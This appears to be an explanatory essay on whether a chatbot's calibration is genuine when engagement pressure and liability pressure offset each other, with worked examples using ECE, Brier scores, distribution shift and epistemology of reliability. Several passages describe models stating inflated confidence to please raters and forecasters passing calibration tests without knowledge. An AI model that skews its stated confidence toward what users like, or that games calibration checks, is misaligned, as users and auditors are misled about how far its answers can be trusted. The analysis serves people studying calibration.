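# Whether calibration produced by offsetting commercial biases is genuine calibration

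## What calibration means and how commercial pressures could cancel

Chatbots that run on language models often say how certain they are of an answer, using phrases such as "I'm 80% sure", "almost certainly" or "this may be wrong". A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. This match can occur because the model's confidence follows the evidence, rising when it has good grounds for an answer and falling when it has poor ones. It can also occur because a company's wish to please its customers raises the model's confidence by about as much as the company's fear of lawsuits lowers it, so that the two errors cancel.

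Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence, but only because those two business pressures happen to offset. Its record may look the same as that of a chatbot whose confidence follows the evidence. Whether it deserves the same trust depends partly on what the match between confidence and accuracy guarantees about the next answer, which is a statistical question, and partly on whether it matters how a correct number came about, which is a philosophical one.

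### Stated confidence and the ways to score it

Stated confidence is the probability, or the wording that stands for one, that a model attaches to its own answer, as in "80% sure that the train leaves from platform 4". Models also compute internal probabilities, which they use to pick each next word, and these can differ from the stated number. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) points out that users normally see only the wording. It gives an example in which the model's internal confidence in an answer is 0.46, while a person who reads its explanation puts the chance that the answer is correct at 0.95. People act on stated confidence, and it is also what a commercial pressure would influence.

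A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of answers it gets right at that confidence. If it gives 200 answers at 80% confidence and 160 are right, it is calibrated at that level. It is overconfident if 140 are right and underconfident if 180 are. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) put six sets of questions to eleven models from 2024 and 2025 and found that the models were overconfident on average, reporting 88% confidence but answering correctly 79% of the time. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, because a single right or wrong answer doesn't show whether 80% was the correct figure.

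A reliability diagram plots the actual rate of correct answers against stated confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The model that got 140 of 200 answers right at 80% stated confidence has a point below the diagonal, at 80% across and 70% up.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. The analyst sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to its number of answers:

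$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total. If a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 80% are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 65% are right, its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The formula discards the sign of each gap, so overconfidence and underconfidence of the same size give the same ECE, which is why Michael and colleagues had to report overconfidence separately.

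The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. An answer given at 80% scores 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong, so a calibrated set of such answers averages 0.16.

### Why calibration alone is a weak property

In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated. Rain follows 30% of those forecasts, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the same example for language models. A model that always reports 0.7 confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish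 easy questions from hard ones.

The Brier score does register the difference. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the standard way of splitting it:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(F - r_F)^2\big]}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(r_F - b)^2\big]}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{b(1-b)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

In this formula, $F$ is the forecast, $r_F$ is how often the event happens after that forecast, $b$ is how often it happens overall (the base rate), and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all occasions. The reliability term measures miscalibration and is zero for the base-rate forecaster. Resolution measures how far the forecasts separate likely cases from unlikely ones. It is also zero for her, so her score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A colleague who forecasts 10% on half the days and 50% on the other half, and is calibrated at both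 figures, has a resolution of 0.04 and a score of 0.17. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) traces the distinction between reliability and resolution to Sanders in 1963. It credits DeGroot and Fienberg, two decades later, with the rule that a forecaster should separate cases as sharply as possible while staying calibrated.

Calibration is still useful. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that it is the whole purpose of having probabilities. He defines it broadly, so that predictions are calibrated for a set of events if they add up to the number of events that occur. Such predictions give the expected number of events "without telling you which ones", which is enough for some purposes. A publisher with 1,000 chatbot answers, each given an 80% chance of being correct, can plan for 200 corrections. But Höltgen adds that the count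 helps only someone who cares equally about each event. If an error about a drug dose does more harm than an error about a film, the publisher needs predictions that add up among the dosage answers alone, and calibration over all 1,000 answers does not guarantee that.

### Engagement pressure and liability pressure

Engagement pressure is any commercial incentive that rewards answers users like. It can reach a model through post-training, which shapes how the model answers people after it has learned to predict text. Developers commonly ask people to compare answers and then train the model toward the ones they prefer. If these raters prefer assured answers to hesitant ones, the model's stated confidence will rise whether or not its accuracy does. Michael and colleagues suggest this as a possible source of overconfidence, but they did not test it.

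Liability pressure is any incentive to avoid blame or lawsuits. A company stands to lose more if its chatbot is confidently wrong about a drug dose than if it is needlessly hesitant about a correct one, so the company has a reason to train it to state lower confidence and add more disclaimers. This pressure may not lower the stated confidence, because a chatbot can add "please consult a doctor" to "I'm 90% sure" without changing the percentage.

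Both kinds of error can also arise without a commercial cause. Michael and colleagues built a test, LifeEval, in which a model guesses a person's age at death and states the probability that the guess falls within a given number of years. For the narrowest margin, the models reported 34.2% on average when the true figure was 9.6%; for the widest, they reported 80.5% when it was 92.0%. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect, and a simple explanation is that confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. So overconfidence on some questions and underconfidence on others is weak evidence that two commercial pressures caused the errors.

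### Three ways to cancel

In the loosest kind of cancelling, errors offset each other only in the overall average. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 80 right, then gives 100 at 50% confidence and gets 60 right. Its average confidence and average accuracy are both 70%, but it is overconfident at 90% and underconfident at 50%. A reliability diagram would show one point below the diagonal and one above it, and the ECE is 0.10. OpenAI's o3 showed a mild case of this on LifeEval, whatever the cause. Its average confidence was 54.1% and its average accuracy was 54.2%, but its ECE was 0.029, or nearly three percentage points.

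Biases can also cancel across questions that share a stated confidence (an offset across questions). Suppose liability pressure lowers the model's confidence on medical questions from a warranted 90% to 80%, and engagement pressure raises its confidence on travel questions from a warranted 70% to 80%. With equal numbers of each, 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right. The point lies on the diagonal of the reliability diagram and the ECE is zero, even though the stated confidence is too low on every medical question and too high on every travel question.

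*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar et al., 2026) gives a starker version. A model gives every answer a confidence of 0.8, and 80% of its answers are right, but the other 20% all confuse minutes with hours. The ECE is zero, yet anyone who knew about the confusion could predict each failure. The paper's mathematics also shows why adjusting the score afterwards does not solve this. If the model had originally reported 0.9, correcting this to 0.8 would lower the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16. Further adjustment would not lower it any more, because the score would still be the same whether or not an answer confused minutes with hours.

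Statisticians call this loss grouping loss. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) devised a way to estimate it and found it in modern networks for both images and text. In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) looked for it in language models by asking Mistral-7B, a small open model, for the birth dates of about 5,000 people. They computed the model's confidence from how consistently it answered, rather than from confidence it stated. The overall calibration curve was close to the diagonal, but when they split the results by nationality, calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people and very poor for Indians and Chinese people.

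An ordinary reliability diagram therefore misses an offset across questions, but a separate diagram for each group can reveal it. Multicalibration requires calibration within every group of a specified collection, so it catches the confusion of minutes with hours only if someone thinks to separate the two. Coarse reporting makes this kind of offset easier. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes stated confidence as a lossy channel, in which many different internal states can produce the same number. In the LifeEval data, 91.4% of the figures from models without extended reasoning were multiples of five.

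The biases cancel most closely when they offset each other within a single answer. Suppose the evidence warrants 80%, engagement pressure adds ten points, liability pressure takes ten away, and the model reports 80%. If this happens on every answer, the stated figures are identical to those of a model under neither pressure. No reliability diagram can then detect the offset, whether it covers all questions or one group of them. Nor can the Brier score or any other statistic computed only from questions, stated confidences and outcomes, because these are the same for both models. Exact cancellation on every answer would be a strange coincidence unless something kept the pressures in balance, such as a developer who regularly checks and corrects calibration. Still, this case raises the philosophical question most clearly, because the record gives no reason to prefer either model.

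### What happens when conditions change

Distribution shift is a change in the mix or kind of questions between the test and later use. It can undo an offset across questions even if the model stays the same. In the example of medical and travel questions, if nine in ten of the answers given with 80% confidence are medical, 88% of them will be right, but if nine in ten are about travel, only 72% will be. An offset within each answer survives a change in the mix as long as the two pushes stay equal on the new questions. Confidence that follows the evidence can also become miscalibrated, because a model may read the evidence badly on a kind of question it has rarely encountered.

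An incentive change is a change in what the developer or the training process rewards or penalises. Suppose a large court award leads a developer to reward caution more heavily, so that the downward push on confidence grows from ten points to twenty. The model then gives 70% confidence to an answer it used to give 80%, on the same evidence. The verdict does not affect a model already in use until the next round of training or a new set of instructions.

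Evidence-tracking confidence is confidence that changes when the evidence changes and stays put when only the incentives change. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, express the part about evidence as a formula. For two bodies of evidence $s$ and $t$ on the same problem,

$$c(x_t) - c(x_s) \approx p^*(x_t) - p^*(x_s)$$

where $c$ is the model's confidence and $p^*$ its actual chance of answering correctly. Calibration does not require this, as they prove. If a model's chance of a correct diagnosis is 40% from the patient's history and 80% once a blood test is in, it can report 60% both times and be calibrated over the pair, having ignored the test. Constant pushes that cancel within each answer, on the other hand, pass this requirement, because they cancel both before and after the new evidence arrives. Such a model fails only the requirement about incentives,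 and it fails that only when the balance between the two pressures moves.

### A developer's norm, and the missing direct evidence

At least one developer asks for more than confidence that matches how often a model is right. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, the company lists calibration as part of honesty. Claude should have "calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning" and avoid conveying beliefs with "more or less confidence than it actually has". Biases that offset each other only across questions violate the second requirement, since some answers convey too much confidence and others too little. Biases that offset exactly within an answer arguably satisfy the second requirement and still violate the first, because the stated confidence rests partly on incentives. Anthropic also addresses both commercial pressures,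 rejecting advice driven by "fear of liability" and products that optimise for engagement, although it does want Claude to be careful about legal and reputational harm to the company. The document describes what Anthropic intends, and the company acknowledges that training may not achieve it.

A 2026 search of the preprint server arXiv for studies showing that a deployed model is calibrated because engagement pressure and liability pressure offset found none. The search did not cover news reports or the wider web, so such a study may still exist. It would have to show that the model is calibrated in use and measure each pressure separately, but even calibration results are scarce. In a review they call illustrative, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public technical reports for recent releases from nine model families.

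## Three models with calibrated scores, compared in numbers

This example uses an invented test of 2,000 questions. Half are everyday questions, about train times or recipes, and half are medical or legal. Three models give the same answers, getting 700 of the everyday questions right (70%) and 900 of the medical and legal ones (90%). They differ only in the confidence they state and in how they arrive at it. The example also assumes that, within each half, the evidence doesn't separate one answer from another, so it warrants exactly 70% confidence in each everyday answer and 90% in each medical or legal one.

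Model A gives 70% confidence on everyday questions and 90% on medical and legal ones, and commercial pressure affects neither figure. Model B gives 80% on every question because engagement pressure adds ten points on everyday questions and liability pressure subtracts ten on medical and legal ones, so its pressures offset across questions. Model C gives the same figures as model A, but engagement pressure adds ten points and liability pressure subtracts ten on every question, so its pressures offset within each answer.

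### The scores on the original test

All three models have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. For both A and C, 70% of the answers given at 70% confidence are right, as are 90% of those given at 90%. B gives 2,000 answers at 80% confidence, and 1,600 of them are right.

A right answer at 70% adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the Brier total and a wrong one adds 0.7² = 0.49, so A's everyday answers average (700 × 0.09 + 300 × 0.49) / 1,000 = 0.21. Its medical and legal answers average 0.09 by the same method, and its average over the whole test is 0.150. B's answers average 0.160, as any calibrated set at 80% does.

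| Model | States on everyday questions | States on medical and legal questions | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 90% | 0 | 0.150 |
| B | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.160 |
| C | 70% | 90% | 0 | 0.150 |

The gap of 0.010 between A and B is the square of B's error, since B is ten points too high or too low on every question. The Brier score is strictly proper. As *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains, a forecaster expects a worse score if she reports anything other than her best estimate. ECE lacks this property, so a forecaster who always reports the base rate can have an ECE of zero.

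Even a difference of 0.010 can matter to someone who uses the answers. Suppose an editor has time to check 1,000 of the 2,000 answers. With model A, she checks the ones marked 70% and finds 300 of the 400 errors. With model B, every answer is marked 80%, so she picks at random and finds about 200. She could sort B's answers by subject, but she would have to know that those on everyday subjects are less reliable, and many people would guess the opposite.

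Model A's 0.150 isn't the best possible score either. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's confidence before it reasons, which estimates its chance of solving the question, from its confidence afterwards, which estimates the chance that its particular answer is right. If everyday answers didn't all look alike, and a model could tell after reasoning that half of them had a 50% chance of being right and the other half a 90% chance, its Brier score would fall to 0.130, and it would be calibrated like the others. So two models can both follow the evidence but differ in how much of it they use.

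### A model that could be reporting its average

Model B has the same record as a base-rate forecaster, which states its overall accuracy every time. Nobody could tell from the 2,000 answers whether B has evidence about difficulty that the two pressures hide. If both pressures disappeared, B would state 70% for some answers and 90% for others, while the base-rate forecaster would still state 80% for all of them.

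*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* calls a forecast useful if its Brier score is lower than the score for stating the overall average every time. Here that benchmark is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.160. Model A scores below it, but model B only equals it and so fails this minimum standard.

B can even score better than A on measured calibration. The number of right answers in a real test varies by chance, so 1,000 answers given at 70% confidence will rarely include exactly 700 right ones. If each answer has a 70% or 90% chance of being right, A's measured ECE on 2,000 questions averages about 0.010 and B's about 0.007, because chance errors partly cancel when all the answers have the same confidence. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove more generally that replacing all of a forecaster's predictions with their average never raises her calibration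 error and often lowers it, on any sample and on every calibration measure known before their paper. A's predictions average 80%, so the replacement turns A into B. They then construct a measure that removes this advantage, but in this example it only brings the two models level, since both are calibrated.

Real models can resemble B without any commercial pressure. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) tested small open models from the Qwen2.5 family and compared ways of measuring confidence on the same 842 questions. For one measure, the models chose a label on a scale from "certain" to "no idea", which the researchers converted to a probability. For another, each model answered every question ten times, and the researchers used the agreement among its answers as the measure of confidence. The labels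 had a lower ECE than agreement (0.037 against 0.070) but a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). The researchers attribute the low ECE to the labels' probabilities clustering near the models' overall accuracy of 28%. The labels resemble B only partly, because they still separated right answers from wrong ones about half as well as agreement did.

Training meant to improve calibration can produce the same pattern. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, another small open model, with a reward for correct answers minus the squared gap between confidence and outcome. This penalty is the Brier score, so it should favour A over B. The model's ECE fell, but its confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On a harder set of mathematics problems its accuracy was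 39.1% lower than on an easier set, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model almost always stating high confidence before this training. Reinforcement learning adjusts a confidence level only as often as the model states it, so low levels were rarely trained. Training on a proper score therefore doesn't guarantee a model like A.

### The formula behind both offsets

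One equation describes all three models. For answer $i$,

$$c_i = e_i + u_i - d_i$$

where $c_i$ is the stated confidence, $e_i$ is the estimate from the evidence, $u_i$ is the upward push and $d_i$ is the downward pull. Call $u_i - d_i$ the net push. In the example the evidence estimate equals the answer's actual chance of being right, $p_i$, so the net push is the whole of the error in the stated confidence.

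For an offset within an answer, push and pull must be equal every time:

$$u_i = d_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

Model C meets this condition, with ten points on each side. An offset across questions needs much less. The net push must average zero among the answers that share a stated confidence $v$, though it isn't zero on the individual answers:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_i - d_i \mid c_i = v\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every } v$$

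Model B states the same confidence for every answer, so it is calibrated if its net push averages zero over the whole test. It does, because the net push is plus ten on half the answers and minus ten on the other half. If a model states several confidence levels, the net push must average zero at each level. If it averages zero only over the whole test, the errors cancel in the overall average but the ECE is above zero.

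The formula also shows why the two scores disagree about B. To compute the ECE, an analyst averages the net push at each stated confidence and only then drops the sign, by which time B's plus ten and minus ten have cancelled. The Brier score squares the error on each answer before averaging:

$$\text{Brier} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(u_i - d_i)^2\big]$$

In the example, the term on the left is 0.150 for all three models, since they give the same answers. The other term is 0.010 for B and zero for A and C.

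A commercial pressure can cancel either another pressure or the model's own misreading of the evidence. Suppose the evidence on everyday questions supports 70% confidence, but a model estimates 80%, and liability pressure lowers its stated confidence by ten points. The model then states the correct 70%, even with no engagement pressure.

Adding and subtracting percentage points is a simplification, because adding ten points to 95% would give 105%. Statisticians often work instead in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of being right and the chance of being wrong, where a shift of any size still gives a valid probability. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) uses an artificial dataset built this way, with 10,000 examples in three clusters. The true log-odds are one unit below the stated figure in one cluster, equal to it in another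 and one unit above it in the third. The overall reliability diagram looks close to calibrated, although the shifts don't cancel exactly. With equal numbers from each cluster, answers stated at 80% would be right about 60%, 80% and 92% of the time, an average of 77%.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then trained a program to group inputs with similar errors, without telling it that the clusters existed. Its map of over- and underconfidence had a correlation of 0.95 with the true one. With enough data, such a method should find that model B is overconfident by ten points on everyday questions and underconfident by ten on the rest, even if nobody had thought to separate the subjects. It would find no such errors in model C, and neither would any other analysis of today's outputs, because C's stated figures are all identical to A's.

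### A different mix of questions

Suppose the same models go into a product where 80% of the questions are everyday ones. Out of 2,000 answers, 1,600 are now everyday, with 1,120 right, and 400 are medical or legal, with 360 right. Model B still assigns 80% confidence to every answer, but only 1,480 (74%) are right, so it is six percentage points overconfident and its ECE is 0.06. Someone who relied on its confidence scores would expect 400 errors and get 520.

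The two 10-point pushes cancel across questions only when the two kinds of question are equally common. The split is now 80/20, so the net push averages 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points.

Models A and C stay calibrated at both 70% and 90%, whatever the mix. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* reports a general version of this result.

This 2024 paper describes earlier work showing that a predictor calibrated within each of a set of groups stays calibrated when the mix changes, provided the groups capture that change. Here the relevant groups are the two kinds of question, and B isn't calibrated within either.

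Brier scores are comparable only on the same set of questions. A's score rises from 0.150 to 0.186 because everyday answers are harder to predict, although the model is as well calibrated as before. B's rises from 0.160 to 0.196, so the gap between A and B is still 0.010. A forecaster who stated the new average of 74% every time would score 0.192, which is now better than B's score.

A released model shows a partial offset of this kind. *Zuse* (2026) presents a decision model for European languages whose calibration error averages 0.035 when measured separately for each source of test questions. This is more than twice the error for all the questions pooled, because overconfidence on some sources offsets underconfidence on others. Nothing suggests that commercial pressure caused this offset, but the same practical advice applies to model B. Anyone who moves it to a new task should recalibrate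 it for that task.

A and C are protected only against changes in the mix of questions. If new everyday questions are harder, so that 60% of the answers are right while the models' evidence estimates stay at 70%, A and C are ten points overconfident on half the test, which gives them an ECE of 0.05. The claims B makes with 80% confidence are then right 75% of the time, so its ECE is also 0.05.

### A change in incentives

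If the mix is even again but the developer worries less about lawsuits, the next round of training could reduce model C's liability pull from ten points to four. Engagement pressure would still add ten, so C would state 76% on everyday questions and 96% on medical and legal ones, six points too high on both, and its ECE would be 0.06. A patient or client who reads "96%" would expect 4 errors in 100 answers and get 10. Model A would not change, because it has neither pressure.

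Yet the altered C remains a better forecaster than the original B. Its Brier score is 0.150 + 0.06² = 0.1536, against 0.160 for B, which is perfectly calibrated. C still gives higher figures to the answers that are more often right. One measure of this is the chance that a random right answer has a higher figure than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.66 for C both before and after the change, and 0.50 for B, the same as chance. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, adding the same amount to every figure leaves this measure unchanged. Anyone who tests the model again can also correct C's errors easily, by reading 76% as 70% and 96% as 90%.

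Removing the liability pull from model B entirely raises its medical and legal figures from 80% to the correct 90%. Its everyday figures stay at 80%, ten points too high. The ECE rises from zero to 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05, so measured calibration gets worse even though every figure that changed is now correct. The Brier score improves from 0.160 to (0.22 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.155.

The calibration error existed before the change but was hidden. Everyday and medical answers both had a confidence of 80%, and the everyday answers were right less often than that while the medical answers were right more often, so the two errors cancelled out. Once the medical answers move to 90%, only the everyday answers remain at 80%, and the error becomes visible because only 70% of them are right.

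*Calibeating* (2022) splits the Brier score into a calibration part and a refinement part, where refinement is the lowest Brier score that anyone could reach by relabelling, or replacing each stated figure with another. The original B states only 80%, which is already the best figure, so its refinement is 0.160 and its calibration part is zero. In the altered B, replacing 80% with 70% and leaving 90% alone lowers the score from 0.155 to 0.150, so the calibration part is 0.005. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to estimate calibration error, measuring it as the improvement available from the best relabelling. On this view, B's calibration error rose because its figures now contain information that someone could use to correct them.

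A developer who watched only the ECE might conclude that removing the liability pull was a mistake and restore it. A smaller change can mislead even more. If the pull weakens only from ten points to nine, B states 80% on everyday questions and 81% on medical and legal ones. The ECE is then 0.095 if each stated figure has its own bin, but 0.005 if everything from 80% to 89% shares one bin. The Brier score falls only from 0.160 to 0.159. With separate bins, the ECE jumps as soon as the two figures differ, then declines to 0.05 as the pull vanishes. If the engagement push on everyday questions also disappears, B becomes identical to A, with an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.150.

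Removing a bias doesn't always improve the forecasts. If model C loses its whole liability pull, it states 80% and 100%, its ECE rises to 0.10 and its Brier score worsens to 0.160. The difference is that C's liability pull was cancelling a push on the same answer, whereas B's was acting alone on the medical and legal questions. In general, when the evidence estimate is right, removing the pull from an answer improves its expected Brier score only if

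$$u_i^2 < (u_i - d_i)^2, \quad \text{that is,} \quad d_i > 2u_i$$

The pull must be more than twice the push. On B's medical and legal questions, the pull is ten points and the push is zero. On C's questions, both are ten points.

Changes that affect both pressures equally don't affect C, because its two pressures still cancel. They can make B's calibration much worse. If both pressures double, B's stated confidence becomes 90% on everyday questions and 70% on medical and legal ones, so its confidence is higher where its answers are more often wrong. The table gives the ECE after each change, starting each time from the original test and treating each stated confidence level separately.

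| Change | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions rise to 80% of the mix | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Everyday accuracy falls to 60%, evidence estimates unchanged | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Liability pull falls from 10 points to 4 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Liability pull disappears | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Both pressures double | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Both pressures disappear | 0 | 0 | 0 |

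## Does it matter where correct confidence comes from?

Models A and C state the same confidence in every answer. A traveller who hears "I'm 70% sure the train leaves from platform 4" is equally likely to reach the right platform whichever model she asked. Two commercial pressures affect C's confidence but not A's, and they happen to cancel each other out.

People who study forecasting and knowledge disagree about whether such a difference should affect trust. On an output-only view, only the forecasts and their outcomes matter. On a robustness view, a good record deserves trust only if it would stay good under likely changes. On a process view, the confidence has to come from the evidence. Most of the arguments concern weather forecasters and human beliefs, so applying them to models A, B and C takes some extrapolation.

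### Judging by the record alone

In *Prequential probability* (1999), Dawid and Vovk defend the weak prequential principle ("prequential" refers to predictions made in sequence). It holds that any measure of how well forecasts agree with events may depend on the forecasts and the events, but not on the strategy used to make the forecasts. A forecaster may not even have a strategy. Their example is a weather forecaster who simply produces a probability of rain each day.

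Two forecasters can issue identical forecasts for a year of weather even if they would have issued different ones had the weather been different. Some measures depend on those unissued forecasts. One compares each day's weather with the probability that the forecaster's strategy gave it before the first day. Nobody can recover that probability from the forecasts she later issued, so the principle excludes the measure. The principle would also rule out rating A above C on a test where both stated the same confidence, even if C would have stated a different confidence under different incentives.

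The practical argument for the principle is that people act on the number. Suppose a patient will pay for a second opinion whenever the chance of an error is above 15%. A and C both give answers with 90% confidence, so she makes the same choice with either and runs the same risk, regardless of how the figure came about. The figure's origin is also hard to discover. A developer can measure how often its model is right at 90% confidence, but it may not know how much of that 90% came from its raters' preference for confident answers.

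The output-only view can be strict. Dawid and Vovk describe testing calibration on parts of the record, which the tester selects by a rule that doesn't use the outcomes. If she picks all the everyday questions, B fails, because it states 80% and is right 70% of the time. Dawid showed in 1985 that if two sequences of forecasts both pass on enough such selections, they must agree in the long run. So enough of this testing rules out all but one set of forecasts, which A and C both issue.

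Another of their tests treats the forecaster as a bookmaker. A gambler starts with £1 and places bets that are fair by the forecaster's own figures. If the forecasts are good, no strategy should make her rich. Against B, she can bet as though everyday answers are right 70% of the time. A right answer then multiplies her money by 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. By B's figures she should expect to break even, since 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1. But after 100 everyday questions, of which B gets 70 right, her £1 has become

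$$0.875^{70} \times 1.5^{30} \approx 17$$

pounds, and after 200 she has about £280. The same strategy leaves her with exactly £1 against C, which already states 70%.

### How an ignorant forecaster passes a calibration test

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) challenges the view that calibration is a sign of knowledge. It proves that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can bring her stated probabilities as close as she likes to the actual frequencies, whatever the weather does. The proof treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who picks the sequence of wet and dry days. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the opponent can defeat her, for instance by making it rain whenever she says less than 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. If she chooses partly at random, she can win using only her own past record. Suppose it has rained on 46% of the days when she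 said 40% and on 44% of the days when she said 50%. A wet day tomorrow would worsen her record at 40% and improve it at 50%, and a dry day would do the opposite. By picking one of the two figures at random, in the right proportions, she can balance the expected harm to her record against the expected improvement in either case. Over time her errors shrink, and they can shrink almost to zero if the probabilities she chooses from are closely spaced.

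The procedure requires the forecaster to learn the outcome of each forecast before she makes the next, but a chatbot in use rarely learns whether its answer was right. A developer that keeps adjusting its models until the reliability diagram looks good is closer to her position. Anyone who judges calibration by outputs alone therefore has to accept that a forecaster can have a calibrated record while knowing nothing about the subject.

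### Stronger tests that still use only outputs

Calibration is one test among many. The Brier score, for example, would show that a forecaster can't tell wet days from dry ones. Brown (2002), in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, lists seven attributes of a set of probability forecasts and warns that no single measure gives a complete picture.

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, turn this reply into a general theory. They imagine a medical board auditing a program that predicts whether patients will survive for five years. The board receives patients' files in one of two versions. In one, each file records what really happened. In the other, a weighted coin toss based on the program's prediction decides what the file records, so a patient with a predicted 70% chance survives on paper 70% of the time. If the board can't tell which version it has, the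 outcomes give it no grounds for rejecting the predictions. In symbols, every test $T$ in some chosen collection must satisfy

$$\Big|\Pr\big[T(i, o_i) = 1\big] - \Pr\big[T(i, \tilde{o}_i) = 1\big]\Big| \leq \varepsilon$$

where $i$ is a patient, $o_i$ the real outcome, $\tilde{o}_i$ the simulated one and $\varepsilon$ a small tolerance. A result of 1 means that the test flags the file.

The test gets harder for the program to pass as the board gets more access to it. With no access, the board has only the files. With sample access it also sees the prediction for each patient, and with oracle access it can ask for predictions about made-up patients. With code access it can read the program itself. Dwork and colleagues prove that passing with sample access is equivalent to multicalibration, for groups that correspond to the board's tests. They also prove, under plausible assumptions about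 which computations are hard, that a program may need to be far more complex than the tests to pass with oracle or code access. They offer this as a scientific argument for letting auditors query a risk-scoring program, since at present they may see only its past predictions.

Model B fails even when the test has no access to the model. A test that flags every file with an everyday question and a right answer flags 35% of the real files and 40% of the simulated ones. Model C passes at every level, including code access. Its stated figures equal the actual chances of being right, so the real and simulated outcomes have the same distribution and no test can separate them. An auditor who read C's code might discover the two offsetting biases, but she still couldn't use the outcomes to refute any of its predictions. Stronger output tests can catch many ignorant forecasters, but C scores exactly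 as well on them as A does.

Even these tests have a limit. *Any Inspection is Manipulable* extends the theorem about ignorant forecasters from one calibration test to an infinite list of them. An ignorant forecaster who knows the list in advance can pass all the tests at once, even if the list contains every calibration test a computer could run. No computer could carry out her method in that case, so nobody will cheat this way in practice. Still, a tester has some reason to keep part of the test secret.

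### Whether the match would last

Testing a chatbot on 2,000 questions is meant to show how far its later answers can be trusted. On the robustness view, the test record alone can't support that inference. There must also be some assurance that whatever made the chatbot's confidence match its accuracy will continue. C's calibration, unlike A's, depends on opposing biases staying equal in strength. On this view, the origin of a confidence figure matters because it shows what could make the figure unreliable.

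Ernest Sosa, Duncan Pritchard and other philosophers have argued for a similar requirement on knowledge, called safety. A belief is safe if it couldn't easily have been false, given how the person formed it. Suppose a station's departure board works today, but a loose cable scrambles it on most days. A passenger who reads the right time off it has a true belief, but she could easily have read a wrong one. If knowledge requires safety, she doesn't know when her train leaves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* draws a related distinction between local reliability, in scenarios connected to the case at hand, and global reliability, across all or many uses of a method. For stated confidence, safety would require that the match between confidence and accuracy couldn't easily have failed.

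Dunn, in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*, develops a requirement of this kind for beliefs that come in degrees. He measures a process by its calibration, counting both the judgments it made and those it would have made in nearby scenarios. In his example, a professor lies to every other student who asks him a question, but Jane has always happened to arrive in an even-numbered place and hear the truth. Her record is perfect, but nobody would call her method reliable, since she could easily have arrived one place earlier. Dunn adds two rules for choosing the scenarios. They may change the surroundings but not the process, and the only patterns they vary are accidental ones.

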